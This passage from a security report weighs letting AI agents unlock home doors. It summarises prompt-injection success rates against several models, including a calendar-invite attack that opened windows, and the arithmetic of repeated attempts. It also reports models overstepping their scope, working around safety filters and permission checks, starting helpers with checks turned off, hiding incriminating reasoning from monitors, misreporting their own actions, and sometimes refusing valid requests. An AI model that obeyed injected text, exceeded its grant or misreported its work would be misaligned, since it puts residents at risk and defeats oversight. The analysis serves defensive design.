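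The second is worse for a resident because, like a planted door code, it would outlast the attack. An agent built on GPT-3.5 repeated this instruction to the user as though it were part of a budget note. That did no harm, but the agent had apparently not detected anything wrong. Claude 2 identified the request as a danger to the home and declined to act without the user's confirmation.

Overall, an agent using GPT-4 followed the hostile instruction in 24% of valid cases. When the researchers put a stock phrase before each instruction to reinforce it, the rate rose to 47%. Claude 2's rate fell from about 11% to 3%, apparently because the phrase made the attack easier to recognize. A version of GPT-4 that OpenAI had trained specifically to call tools followed the instruction in about 7% of valid cases, with or without the phrase.

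GPT-4 complied in 30% of the physical-harm cases, and the average across all the agents was 19.5%. Both figures seem to pool the plain and reinforced versions. Zhan and colleagues give no separate rate for locks.

All of these models are obsolete, and the rates are not evidence about an agent installed today. The test was also artificial. The tools were simulated, the hostile instruction was usually the only content in the field, and each case allowed a single attempt with fixed wording. A real attacker could surround the instruction with plausible text or revise it after a failure.

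One finding is still useful for design, however. The user's original request predicted whether an attack would succeed better than the attacker's goal did. Attacks succeeded more often through fields that can hold almost anything, such as the body of a post, than through narrow ones, such as the title of a calendar event. For the errand, this suggests that a form on which the cleaner can only choose "arrived" or "running late" would be safer than an open message. But a narrow field is only relatively safe. The title of a calendar event was one of the benchmark's examples of a restricted field, and Nassi and colleagues later used that field to open the windows.

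### Injection rates in 2026

Models have become much harder to steer since then. The current rates come from outside tests and from system cards, the safety reports that AI companies publish about their models. These sources differ in their attacks, tasks and numbers of attempts, so a lower rate for one company doesn't establish that its model is safer.

OpenAI reports separate results for direct injection, in which the attacker is the person typing in the chat, and indirect injection, in which the attack is hidden in outside content. According to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026), direct attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded about 0.05% of the time in results that OpenAI added to its system card in August. Indirect attacks succeeded 3.77% of the time, roughly 75 times as often. The indirect rates for two sister models, Terra and Luna, were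 3.32% and 2.94%.

According to Cross, OpenAI reported in October that the newer GPT-6 Sol was 99.99% robust against direct attacks and 97.13% robust against indirect ones, which implies that about 2.87% of the indirect attacks succeeded. The indirect figure is the relevant one for an agent that reads a stranger's messages, so a headline quoting 99.99% would mislead a resident.

Part of the difficulty is finding attacks strong enough to be informative. OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) explains that the company's latest models had saturated the commonly used robustness tests, scoring so well that the tests could no longer reveal much. OpenAI therefore trained an attacking model, GPT-Red, which generated the direct attacks in the August results. A near-perfect score on an older test with fixed wording is weak evidence that an agent can resist an attacker who adapts.

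Anthropic's figures for Claude Opus 5 are lower. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that no attack succeeded in 129 scenarios where the model operated a web browser. In a broader test by the security firm Gray Swan, 2.0% of attacks succeeded when the attacker had 15 attempts, compared with 5.5% for Opus 4.8.

Zero in 129 is a very good result, but it doesn't prove immunity. If the scenarios were a random sample of the situations a browser agent meets, a true failure rate of up to about 2.3% would still be consistent with the result at the 95% confidence level. Opus 5 also isn't Anthropic's newest model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 followed on 1 September. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reviews the November card for their successors, which has its own section on prompt injection. The Opus 5 rates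 therefore may not apply to other current Claude models.

There is less evidence on Google. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a public competition in which 464 people made 272,000 injection attempts against 13 leading models. About 3% of the attempts (8,648) succeeded, including at least one against every model. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest attack success rate, 8.5%, and Claude Opus 4.5 had the lowest, 0.5%.

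Google has since moved on to Gemini 4. PromptArmor, a security vendor, says its *FrontierBreach* benchmark is the only known one with any successful attack on Gemini 4 Carbon. If so, the model resists most published tests but can still fail. The claim doesn't include a rate to compare with OpenAI's 2.87%, and the benchmark's scenarios involve office work such as analysing a bond portfolio.

### The same model with very different rates

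The success rate of attacks on Claude Opus 4.5 varied widely by test. It was 0.5% in the public competition and 4.7% for a single attempt on a Gray Swan benchmark of very strong attacks, according to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*. When Anthropic tested the model as a browser agent against an attacker that combined many known techniques, the rate was 8.0% for the model alone and 1.4% with the company's improved safeguards.

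Those safeguards were part of Anthropic's browser product. If a resident connects the same model to a lock through other software, the safeguards may be missing, and the 8.0% figure might be the better estimate.

How often these attacks succeed also depends on the type of task. VentureBeat reports that Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, resisted all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment. When the model operated a graphical interface with extended reasoning turned on and no safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. A household agent that opens the lock maker's app and taps its buttons is closer to the graphical setting. An agent that can only call a narrow unlocking tool may be closer to the coding setting, although these tests did not include unlocking a door.

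### What a small rate means over many attempts

A stranger who can email the resident can do so repeatedly, so the success rate for one attempt understates the risk. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Independence here means that you learn nothing from a failed attempt about whether the next one will succeed.

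| Success rate per attempt | Chance of success within 10 attempts | Chance of success within 100 attempts | Attempts needed for an even chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% (Opus 4.5 in the competition) | 5% | 39% | 139 |
| 2.87% (GPT-6 Sol, OpenAI's tests) | 25% | 95% | 24 |
| 8.5% (Gemini 2.5 Pro in the competition) | 59% | More than 99.9% | 8 |

At 2.87%, someone who sent one hostile message a day would pass the even chance in under a month.

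The available measurements contradict the independence assumption. For Opus 4.5, where the attack success rate is 4.7% for one attempt, the formula predicts 38% after ten attempts and 99% after a hundred. The Decoder reports measured rates of 33.6% and 63%. The gap was larger for Opus 4.6 in the graphical interface. The formula predicts a rate above 78% by the eighth attempt, but it took 200 attempts to reach 78.6%. Safeguards reduced the rate at 200 attempts to 57.1%.

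A likely explanation is that attack success rates vary widely between situations, which the average doesn't show. Suppose half of all household agents always resist a certain kind of attack and the other half fall for it 10% of the time. The average success rate is 5%, from which the formula predicts a 99% chance of success after a hundred attempts. The true average would be close to 50%, because the attacker would eventually get through to nearly all of the weaker agents and none of the others. Households as a group are therefore safer than the formula suggests, but residents with a weaker agent are not, and they have no easy way of finding out that they have one.

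The formula can also err in the other direction, because it assumes the same chance every time, whereas a person who learns from each failure may improve. The table is therefore a rough guide to how quickly small rates add up, not a forecast for any particular home.

An attacker who doesn't care which home opens doesn't need to try the same one repeatedly. Nassi and colleagues point out that attacking more people takes almost no extra effort, since it only means sending the invitation to more addresses. If a thousand households had comparable agents and the average success rate were 0.5%, one invitation to each would produce five successes on average, whether or not the attempts were independent.

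## Wrong doors, disclosed codes and actions beyond the task

An agent can open the wrong door even when nobody is trying to trick it. It may misread an ordinary request, give a code to the wrong person, or use more of the resident's authority than the task requires. Researchers have measured misread requests in several simulated homes. The evidence on overreach comes mainly from AI companies' tests of their own models, mostly on coding and office work.

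### Wrong doors

Suppose a house has a front door, a side door and a garage, and the installer named their locks "Entrance 1", "Entrance 2" and "Entrance 3". The resident mentions only "the front door", so the agent has to guess which lock that is. If it guesses wrong, the lock it chose still receives a valid command, opens and reports success, so the agent can't tell from the reply that it made a mistake.

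Guessing is more dangerous when a device is missing. If the front-door lock has disconnected and dropped off the agent's device list, the agent should report that it can't open the door, but it might open a different one. *SimuHome* (Seo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) recorded this kind of substitution in a simulated home. When a user asked to warm the kitchen with its heat pump, which didn't exist, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 ran the heat pump in the living room.

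Half of the study's 600 tasks were impossible in some way, and a model passed those only if it explained the problem to the user. GPT-5.1, the strongest model in the study, passed 92% of the impossible tasks in which the user named a device and a setting, but only 50% of those in which the user described a need, such as by saying the room felt sticky. "Unlock Entrance 1" is therefore probably a safer instruction than "Let her in". GPT-4.1 often recognized that a vaguer request was impossible and still responded badly, so better information about the home would not have prevented those errors.

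*HomeBench* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2025) tested models on a larger scale, with more than 170,000 instructions for 100 virtual homes. One reason it gives for studying invalid requests is that a model might unlock a door by mistake. GPT-4o scored 0% when an instruction covered several devices and every part of it was impossible.

That figure understates the model's performance, because a single missed part failed the whole instruction. GPT-4o scored 55% on the same instructions when measured by F1, which gives partial credit for each operation. With four worked examples in its prompt, it handled 62% of the instructions without any mistake.

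GPT-4o also did better on impossible requests for a single device (79%) than on valid ones (47%). Some of its failures were only formatting errors, but in others it refused a request it could have carried out. The benchmark counts a wrongful refusal and a wrongful action equally, although at a front door the refusal leaves the cleaner waiting outside and the wrongful action may let in a stranger.

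Newer models do much better. In *Increasing Resilience of Smart Home Agents*, Terrazas and Cotilla-Sanchez (2026) tested six models on 250 of the benchmark's hardest instructions, which mix possible and impossible parts. GPT-5-mini reached an F1 score of 86% without any special preparation, compared with 28% for GPT-4o in the original study. But a model with a high F1 score can still make mistakes on many instructions. In the original study, OpenAI's o3-mini also scored 86% on instructions of this type when given worked examples, but it completed only 38% of them without a mistake.

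Asking a question is often the right response to an ambiguous request. In *SMH-Bench* (2026), a set of 1,100 simulated tasks from the appliance maker Midea and several universities, Claude Sonnet 4.6 handled 61% of ambiguous requests correctly when it had to answer immediately from a summary of the home, and 91% when it could look up rooms and devices first. The researchers also examined the errors of another model, DeepSeek-V3.2, and found that it tended to act on too little information when it couldn't look things up.

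Gemini 3.1 Pro's success rate also depended on the size of the home, falling from 95% in simple homes to 84% in one with 135 devices. The simulated devices include smart locks, but these scores also cover lights, curtains and ovens, so they aren't error rates for doors.

### Wrong hours and cancelled visits

The cleaner's two-hour window could also be set in the wrong time zone. If the agent schedules an unlock for "10:00" without a time zone, and the scheduling service uses Coordinated Universal Time, a door in New York would open at 5:00 a.m. in winter, and a recurring schedule would repeat the mistake every Tuesday.

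Handling a cancelled visit correctly depends on the agent's memory. Suppose the agent's saved notes include a standing instruction to let the cleaner in on Tuesdays, and the resident mentions on Sunday that the cleaner is away this week. The agent has to connect the two and follow the newer information for this visit only. If it retrieves just the saved note, it will treat anyone who writes "I'm outside" on Tuesday morning as the expected cleaner.

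Success rates from *SMH-Bench* when models could look things up suggest that tasks involving time are harder for them than simple device control.

| Model | Direct command | Ambiguous request | Scheduled or triggered task | Use of remembered preferences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94% | 92% | 64% | 86% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 93% | 91% | 69% | 80% |
| GPT-5.4 | 94% | 85% | 49% | 74% |
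| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 87% | 85% | 64% | 74% |

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have all released newer models since, so the exact rates are probably out of date, but the pattern is still informative for the errand. "Unlock the front door" is a direct command, which these models handled best, while "Tuesdays between 10:00 and 12:00" belongs with the scheduled tasks, which all four handled worst.

Seo and colleagues suggest that the difficulty comes from a lack of error messages. When a model sends an invalid command directly to a device, it receives an error message and can try again. More than 40% of the successful direct-control tasks in their study included such a recovery. When a model schedules a command, it receives only confirmation that the simulator has registered it, and no error if the command later fails.

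The researchers asked GPT-4.1 to review its own schedules, before and after they ran. It repaired at most 18.5% of its failures on tasks that depended on another device finishing, and none on tasks that required two devices to finish at the same time. When the system immediately told the model that a scheduled command had failed, it recovered in 55% to 67% of cases. That remedy would not help with a mistaken unlock, such as opening the side door at the wrong hour, because the command succeeds and the system has no failure to report.

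Stronger reasoning helps with some tasks more than others. Some of the study's impossible requests contained contradictory times, such as a wrong current time. GPT-5.1 caught every impossible request to schedule something for a set time, whereas GPT-4.1 caught 12%. But GPT-5.1 correctly completed only 60% of the possible ones. It also took an average of 79 seconds to handle a direct command, a long wait for someone at a door.

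### A code in the agent's memory

A door code in the model's context can reach the wrong person even when nobody has lied to the agent or hidden an instruction for it. Suppose the resident has saved the cleaner's code in the agent's notes. A plumber writes to ask how to get in, and the agent, trying to be helpful, sends the code. It could also include the code in a weekly summary that it posts to a calendar the family shares with a babysitter.

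A disclosed code, like a planted one, works without the agent, so the agent's limit of two unlocks per visit no longer applies. If the lock enforces the Tuesday window, the plumber's attempt on Thursday will fail. If only the agent enforces it, the code will work at any time until someone changes it. The lock's history would then show the plumber's entry under the cleaner's code, which could cast suspicion on the cleaner.

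The home-control benchmarks measure whether models operate devices correctly, but none of their task categories covers keeping a code secret. The closest evidence comes from tests with other kinds of private information. In *PrivacyLens* (2024), Shao, Li and colleagues gave models access to personal details and simulated tasks such as writing an email to someone who should not learn them. GPT-4 leaked sensitive information in about 26% of cases and Llama-3-70B in about 39%, even when instructed to protect privacy.

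The models did better when the researchers only asked them whether sharing a detail would be appropriate. An agent that correctly answers "Should the plumber have the cleaner's code?" may therefore still send the code while arranging the plumber's visit. Both models are now old, and the study did not involve door codes, so its percentages are weak evidence of how often a current household agent would leak a door code.

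Someone can also ask for the code under a false or unverifiable pretext, such as "I'm covering for your usual cleaner". Anthropic reports in its September system card that Claude Mythos 5.1 accepts unverifiable claims of authorization somewhat more readily than Opus 5 did. The finding comes from a general audit of the model's behaviour, but a replacement cleaner's message is this kind of claim. The agent can't tell whether the message is true by reading it more carefully, because an honest replacement might write the same words.

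Holiday lets would give an agent many more chances to make this mistake. A host's agent might hold codes for several flats and spend all day answering strangers, most of whom have a legitimate reason to ask how to get in. If it matches a message to the wrong booking, last week's guest could receive this week's code. Hotels that let an agent answer guests or issue room keys would face a similar problem. A broker that keeps the code out of the model removes this particular risk.

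### More than the errand needed

Overreach means using authority the agent has but wasn't given for the task. Suppose the cleaner has used both unlocks by 11:40 and is locked out again. An agent signed in as the resident could let the cleaner back in by creating a new keypad code, changing its own limit or opening the garage, none of which the resident approved. A likely cause is that developers train agents to finish tasks, so a model may treat a restriction as an obstacle to get around.

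OpenAI built a test of whether a model goes beyond its intended scope when a task is difficult or impossible. GPT-5.6 Sol, running without the safeguards of the released product, went beyond its authorized target 48% of the time. GPT-6 Astra did so 0% of the time.

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published with Astra on 3 September, also reports improvement in more ordinary work. In a simulation of more than 54,000 of the company's own coding tasks, Astra received roughly half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol. In browsing and office tests, it was significantly less likely to make unauthorized transactions or take excessive access. However, Astra was less likely to reveal incriminating information in its written reasoning, which makes misbehaviour harder for a monitor to detect.

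The improvement did not carry over reliably to the next version. On 28 September, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI was scrapping the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra over safety concerns from internal testing (CNA, *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests*, 2026). OpenAI confirmed the decision the same day. Ray (2026) reports in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* that Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said the model showed high levels of deception. It was also willing to go beyond its original request without checking back for directions.

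Geo News' *OpenAI scraps planned October launch of GPT-6.1 Astra over safety concerns* (2026) adds that the tests raised doubts about whether the model accurately reported its own actions. If an agent created a spare code without being asked and then reported only "I let the cleaner in", the resident would not know there was a code to delete.

OpenAI caught the problem before release, so the episode is evidence that its testing can work. It also means a resident can't assume an agent will stay within its limits after an update just because the previous version did. Many agents run on a company's servers, where the company can replace the model without the resident doing anything.

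According to the same system card, Anthropic's monitoring of its own daily use caught rare cases in which Mythos 5.1 worked around safety filters or broken permission checks, sometimes by overstating what the user had authorized. In very rare cases, the model started helper agents with their permission checks turned off. Together, these cases made up less than 0.01% of monitored responses. Anthropic also reports that Mythos 5.1 is less likely than earlier models to ignore explicit constraints, which is a reason to state the limit of two unlocks outright.

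Unlike these company tests, the older *ToolEmu* (2023) involved a lock. Ruan, Dong and colleagues wrote 144 test cases for 36 sets of tools, one of which controlled an August smart lock. GPT-4 generated the tools' responses, so the team could study dangerous situations without operating real tools. The user's instructions were harmless but left out something important, and the agent had to notice the gap rather than assume it had permission.

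A second model judged the results and found failures in 23.9% of cases even for the safest agent. Human reviewers agreed that 68.8% of the failures it identified could really happen. If that share held for the safest agent and the judge missed nothing, the true rate would have been about 16%. These figures cover all 36 sets of tools, not just the lock, and describe models from 2023.

### From simulated homes to real ones

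Simulators can miss faults that appear on physical devices. In *SimVerity*, Zhan, Li and colleagues (2026) repeated simulated tests on real smart lights and filmed the results. All 240 trials had passed in the simulator, but the camera recorded 42 failures lasting less than a second. In some of these, the agent's command to turn off a light had gone through and the software usually showed the light as off, but the light was still on a tenth of a second later.

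A brief delay in a light is harmless, but a delay in a lock's reported status could mislead an agent. The researchers note that smart locks check the position of their own bolts, but that Home Assistant checks the locks' status only every 30 seconds. An agent that checked too soon after unlocking the door could read "locked", conclude that the command had failed and use the cleaner's second unlock on a door that was already unlocked.

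An agent that counts visits with a door sensor could also miscount. In one of the study's tests, 20 physical cycles of a sensor produced 85 recorded changes. If each cycle was one opening and one closing, the correct number was 40. An agent that used those records to count the cleaner's entries might refuse a legitimate second visit or report an intruder who wasn't there.

Terrazas and Cotilla-Sanchez connected their agent to a working Home Assistant system with a temporary token that the user could revoke. The agent switched real lights on and off. When the researchers asked for information from a restricted part of the system, the agent tried to get it with the tools it had, but they could not reach it. To reduce the risk, the trial left out all critical devices, presumably including door locks.

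None of these studies and company reports describes a real break-in through an AI agent. They cover how models behaved in tests and in the companies' own work, not burglaries or insurance claims, so they can't rule one out.

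## Deciding which door actions to delegate, and who may delegate them

The resident has to decide which actions to delegate before choosing a credential. For each action, it helps to ask how bad a mistake would be and how much of it someone could undo. An agent that can only check whether the door is locked does little harm if it misreads a request. With the same mistake, an agent that can unlock the door could let a stranger in, and one that can create codes could let the stranger come back next week.

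### From reading the lock to changing its settings

The ranking below is a judgement about an ordinary front door, from the smallest grant to the largest.

| Action | Likely harm from a mistake | What undoing it achieves | Needed for the errand? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read the lock's state | An outsider learns that the door is open or the house is empty | Nothing recalls the information, but the door stays shut | Yes, to confirm each command |
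| Lock | Someone is stuck outside | Unlocking again usually solves it | Yes, after each entry |
| Unlock once | A stranger walks in | Relocking stops the next person but not the first | Yes, at most twice per visit |
| Create a code | Anyone who learns the code can enter repeatedly | Deleting it stops later entries, if the deletion reaches the lock | No |
| Add a user | Somebody gains their own account, and perhaps the power to invite others | Removing the user may leave behind codes they created | No |
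| Change settings | Automatic locking, alerts or the agent's own limits stop working | Someone first has to notice the change | No |

Reading the lock is the first action to delegate because it can't open the door. It still carries some risk, since a lock's history can show that nobody has come home since Friday, which is more useful to a burglar than knowing that the bolt is closed now. A resident could reasonably let the agent read the lock's current state but not its history.

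Locking a door is usually the safe choice, but it can still go wrong. For example, the agent might lock out a cleaner who has stepped out to the bins without a phone.

A door code gives away more control than a single unlock, though both let the cleaner in. After a single unlock, the next entry needs another request, which the resident or a broker can refuse. Once a code exists, whoever holds it decides when to use it and whom to tell. Permission to create codes is broader still, because the agent can then delegate access itself, choosing who gets a code and with what limits.

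In the errand, the agent gets two unlocks on each of 52 Tuesdays, so it can open the door at most 104 times a year, always between 10:00 and 12:00. But a single code issued by mistake with no end date can open the door any number of times, at any hour of any day.

A code can also be the safer choice if the resident creates it personally and the lock enforces the Tuesday hours, because the code then won't work at other times, no matter who asks. Letting the agent create codes would give it much broader access, which the errand doesn't require.

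Standing rules deserve the same caution. In *Rethinking Access Control and Authentication for the Home Internet of Things (IoT)*, He, Golla and colleagues (2018) contrast a babysitter who unlocks the door from inside the house with one who sets a rule to unlock it whenever anyone rings the bell. The first babysitter can see who is there, but the rule lets in everyone who rings, even after the babysitter has gone home.

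### Where the platforms draw the line

The big platforms treat unlocking as more dangerous than locking, which fits the ranking. As of April 2026, Google's *Secondary User Verification*, the rules for companies that connect devices to Google Assistant, required a PIN for unlocking a lock, opening a door, garage, gate or window, and disarming an alarm. It also required one for switching a camera on or off and for changing a home's network equipment. Locking a door required only a "yes".

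Google will not certify a product that leaves out these checks. But the list has no entry for creating a code or adding a user, both of which are more serious than a single unlock. Whether a check applies also depends on how the maker classifies the device. Opening something registered as a window requires a PIN, but a motor that opens the same window would not require one if it were registered as an ordinary switch. This may be why Gemini could open windows without a PIN in the calendar experiments by Nassi and colleagues.

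When Google first let the Gemini app control homes in 2024, it excluded some actions on gates, cameras, locks, doors and garage doors. The programmer Willison (2024) took this as a sign that Google had considered prompt injection "at least a bit".

The exclusion annoyed people who had been opening doors by voice. In *Gemini can't control devices that require a PIN*, a post on Google's support forum, ElPell described opening the garage by speaking to a watch while cycling home, until Gemini replaced the older assistant. A Google community specialist replied in 2025 that Gemini "blocks actions that could compromise home security" and suggested switching back to Google Assistant, which could still open the garage with a PIN. Google may have restricted Gemini because it was cautious about language models, or because it had not finished the feature.

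The rule was still in place in April 2026, when Google's help page stated that the Gemini app could not unlock a door, complete any security action that needs a PIN, or add or delete devices. The app sends these requests to the Google Home app, where the person can act directly. The page also warns that home controls are for convenience and that users should not rely on them for anything critical to safety or security.

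It is less clear whether Gemini can lock and unlock doors through Google's speakers. AnishKattukaran (2025), Google's chief product officer for home products, wrote on the same forum that Gemini supported all the old assistant's actions. The lock maker Nuki tells its customers that the switch to Gemini ended both locking and unlocking by voice, because of the PIN requirement. Nuki's page is undated and still offers "lock the front door" as an example command, so part of it may be out of date. Residents would have to test the commands on their own speakers.

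Constantin reported that outside agents connecting through Google's Home MCP could not unlock doors at its launch. Keverenge (2026), in *Google Home gets more reliable Gemini commands, faster timers*, reports that since November these agents can create and update household automations. It is unclear from the November report whether an automation written by an agent can unlock a door, which matters a good deal because an automation is a standing rule. Google's January update is a hopeful precedent because it let automations arm a security system but, according to the release notes, "no disarm yet".

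According to Amazon's developer documentation, last changed on 30 September 2026, Alexa cannot unlock a door until someone enables the feature for that lock in the Alexa app. Locking needs no such step. Consumer Reports said that when Amazon introduced the feature, the owner had to re-enter the account password and set a PIN, which was then required for every unlock. Three wrong attempts turned the feature off. The current documentation doesn't include these details.

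These rules are decent evidence that companies with many customers consider unlocking a special case. They don't amount to an industry standard, since a resident can still give an agent full access to Home Assistant, including every connected lock. A rule that refuses all unlocking, or allows it with a PIN, is also too blunt to restrict a particular cleaner to entering only on Tuesdays and only twice.

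### Should agents stay away from locks?

Automated Home's *Why giving AI total control over Home Assistant* recommends reserving control of locks, alarms and camera recording for humans and limiting AI to keeping logs, sending alerts and making suggestions. The article is a weak source because it was produced with AI assistance and relies on two security audits that it doesn't name. The measured injection rates and the fact that nobody can undo an entry are better reasons for this position.

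Excluding the agent from door actions works well for the cleaner errand most weeks. The resident sets up a keypad code for Tuesday mornings and the cleaner uses it, with no agent involved. If the cleaner forgets the code, the agent can tell the resident that someone is at the door, and the resident can open it from the lock's app.

The arrangement fails when the resident is on a flight or in a meeting and the cleaner has to wait outside. An agent would be most useful then, but also most dangerous, because the resident isn't available to check a message such as "I've swapped days and lost the code".

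Barring assistants from unlocking doors can also push people towards less protected methods. In *Gemini stops ability to unlock locks*, a thread on a forum for Wyze products, Joe described losing a PIN-protected unlock command in the car after the move to Gemini. Another user suggested a workaround through the lock maker's own automations that would have opened the door without the PIN. This is a single exchange, so it is little evidence of how many people do this. Better tools for people would reduce the temptation to use such workarounds. Keverenge also reports that Google is testing home keys in its phone wallet for compatible locks, which would let a person at the door get in without asking an assistant.

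Residents text door codes to friends, use the same code for everyone and forget to delete it when a cleaner leaves. If that is the alternative, giving an agent a narrow grant could be an improvement. A permanent code works for all 168 hours of the week, while the grant for the errand lasts two hours and allows two unlocks.

This comparison is a bit too generous to the agent. A carelessly shared code endangers the home only if it reaches the wrong person, whereas anyone who has the agent's address can message an agent that reads incoming messages. The agent also replaces the old risk only if the resident deletes the old code. If the cleaner keeps a permanent code as a backup, the household has both risks. The strength of the argument therefore depends on the household's present habits, and it's a poor argument for someone who already gives each visitor a separate code with an end date.

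The limits on a narrow grant also have to be enforced outside the model. If the Tuesday limit exists only in the agent's instructions, a successful injection can make the model ignore it, and the 1.2% figure becomes meaningless. If a lock or broker controls which door the agent can open, when, and how many times, the worst result of one bad decision is an unwanted entry on a Tuesday morning. That is still serious, particularly if a child is at home, but a resident could sensibly accept this limited risk in return for fewer mornings with the cleaner stuck outside.

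For this errand, it seems reasonable to let the agent read the lock's state, lock the door and request a single unlock, provided that something outside the model enforces those limits. Without that enforcement, the advocates of exclusion are right, and the agent should only pass on messages. In either case, the agent has no reason to create codes, add users or change settings.

### Who in a household decides

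All of this assumes that one resident may decide for the whole house. In most homes, several people have different claims on the front door. He et al. studied what people want in this situation, but without AI agents.

The researchers first ran a pilot survey of 31 people to choose 22 things that home devices can do, such as playing music, viewing a lock's history or setting a rule for the lock. For the main study, they recruited 425 adults in the United States through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a site for paid online tasks. Each participant considered one randomly chosen action and decided whether each of six people should be able to use it always, sometimes or never: a spouse, a 16-year-old, an 8-year-old, a visiting relative, a babysitter and a neighbour. Participants then explained their reasons and rated how inconvenient a wrong decision by the system would be.

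Averaged over all the actions, 93.5% of participants would always give their spouse access. The share was 18.1% for a visiting relative, 10.3% for a babysitter, 8.3% for the younger child and 0.7% for a neighbour. Preferences also varied between functions of a single device. Averaged across relationships, about a quarter of participants would never let the other person answer the door through the system, but 76.8% would never let them delete the lock's history. Even for a spouse, only 68.4% would always allow deletion.

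Administrative functions, such as adding users and devices, followed the same pattern. Nearly 90% of participants would always allow a spouse to use them, about 40% would always allow a teenager, and under 20% would always allow anyone else. Among participants who would never let a neighbour set rules for the lock, 92.9% said it would be a major inconvenience if the system mistakenly let the neighbour do so. These answers support ranking setting standing rules and adding users above everyday use of the door.

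Participants also worried about wrongful refusals. Among those who wanted someone to have access to the lock's rules, 58.8% thought a mistaken refusal would be a major inconvenience, and many were afraid of being locked out, so an agent that refuses whenever it is unsure would not satisfy them.

The study split 425 participants across 22 actions, or about 19 per action, so the figures for any one action are rough. The situations were also imaginary, and some participants had never used such devices. The list of actions had no separate entry for simply unlocking a door, and the study did not cover cleaners.

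The nearest equivalent to a cleaner is a babysitter, who also comes to do a job while the owner is out. He et al. suggest default settings that let visitors use devices only while inside the house and never let them operate locks or doors. Both rules would stop a cleaner waiting outside from unlocking the door. Yet two-thirds of participants chose "sometimes" when asked whether a babysitter could answer the door. The defaults make sense as a starting point, but owners need to be able to make an exception to let a cleaner in.

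He and colleagues propose writing exceptions as rules that specify the action, the kind of person and the context. The errand fits this form: unlock the front door, for the cleaner, on Tuesday mornings with at most two uses. The contexts they list include time and recent usage, and about half of the participants thought recent usage should affect access. This suggests that a resident could sensibly start an agent with a small grant and extend it if the first few weeks go well.

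An agent doesn't belong in any of the survey's six groups. If it signs in as the resident, the system gives it something like a spouse's access, and nothing in the survey suggests that people would want software to have that. A babysitter's access, which is tied to one job, is a closer match.

### When a partner is the danger

Participants gave their spouses access because they trusted them and thought married people should be equals. Some feared that a mistaken refusal would start an argument, and one wrote, "I would not want my spouse to think I did not trust them." Equal access is a reasonable default for most couples. However, the survey recorded only the wishes of the person granting access, not those of the spouse.

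In an abusive relationship, one partner can use the same lock to control the other. He and colleagues mention abusive partners among the people whose legitimate access to a home makes them a threat. Zeng and Roesner (2019), in *Understanding and Improving Security and Privacy in Multi-User Smart Homes*, observe that smart homes are often poorly designed for several users and sometimes lack basic access control. Often one person installs the lock and keeps the owner's account. That person can check when their partner goes out, remove the partner's code or refuse to give them one.

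An agent makes this kind of surveillance easier. Instead of opening the app and reading the history, someone can ask the agent to report every departure and every late return. The agent needs only read permission, the smallest grant in the ranking above. That ranking is based on the risk of letting in outsiders, so the permission most harmful to a person living with a controlling partner is at the bottom.

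To reduce the danger, every adult in the household should know that the agent exists, see the same record of what it reads and does, and be able to stop it without asking the account holder. This won't help much if one partner is too frightened to object.

Removing an adult resident's access is a harder case because a controlling partner could do it to lock the other out, while someone escaping abuse may urgently need it to keep the abuser from coming back. An agent can't tell from one person's account which is happening, so it should leave the decision to a person and, where necessary, to a court or the police.

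### Rented homes and workplaces

In a rented home, the person entitled to control the door usually isn't the building's owner. A landlord may have installed the lock and still hold its administrator account, which has the highest level of access in the software, but that account doesn't override the tenant's rights. In most places, the law limits when a landlord may enter the home, and it commonly requires advance notice except in an emergency.

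A landlord's AI agent might arrange a boiler repair and send the plumber a door code for Thursday. The lock will accept the code because the request came from the owner's account, but the visit may still be unlawful if the tenant has had no notice. The agent should therefore need proof of the tenant's agreement, or of another legal ground for entry, before it requests access. When a tenancy ends, so does the tenant's authority over entry, and the tenant's own agent should lose access on the same day as the tenant.

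A tenant can normally invite a cleaner, but the cleaner may first have to pass through a shared entrance, and the tenant's right to let in a guest doesn't usually include the right to create codes for the whole building. The tenant's agent might then hold a grant for the flat's door but have to ask the building manager about the street door.

Google's system already separates some of these roles in private homes. According to PhoneArena, household managers can assign passcodes to members and create them for guests. Having this permission in the app does not establish that the manager has the legal right to issue codes, which depends on the lease.

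At work, the authority to grant door access belongs to the employer, or to whoever runs the building on its behalf. An employee's pass doesn't normally allow them to admit a friend, so they can't authorize an agent to do it either. If someone asks an assistant to issue a contractor's pass for Saturday, the request should go to the security or facilities staff, who can grant it under the company's rules. A receptionist who already issues visitor passes could delegate that task to an agent within the same limits. The log should name the agent as well as the receptionist, so that it doesn't show the receptionist issuing passes they never saw.

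### The way out stays free

No resident, landlord or employer should give an agent the power to keep people in. Building and fire codes generally require that a door on an escape route open from the inside without a key, a code or any special knowledge. Exceptions, such as prisons and some hospital wards, have their own safeguards. In a fire, the electricity and internet may fail, people may not be able to see, and someone who has never used the building has to get out in seconds, without waiting for a model to interpret a request.

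Electronic locks in public buildings usually control only entry, and the inside handle works whatever the software has done. Where a magnet holds the door shut from both sides, the rules typically require the magnet to release when the power fails or the fire alarm sounds. A lockdown command should keep people from coming in without stopping anyone from leaving.

Rules for private houses are often looser, and some older doors have a bolt that needs a key on both sides. Before a resident lets an agent lock any door, they should make sure that everyone who sleeps in the house can open it from the inside when the power and internet are off.

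## Choosing between shared codes, guest users and capability tokens

A resident who lets an agent read the lock, lock the door and request single unlocks needs a credential that allows those actions and little else. They can share an existing secret, such as a door code or the password to their account with the lock maker. They can register the agent or the cleaner as a guest user, with a separate entry in the lock's list of users. Or they can issue a capability token, which contains its permissions and conditions and lets its holder add further conditions before passing it on.

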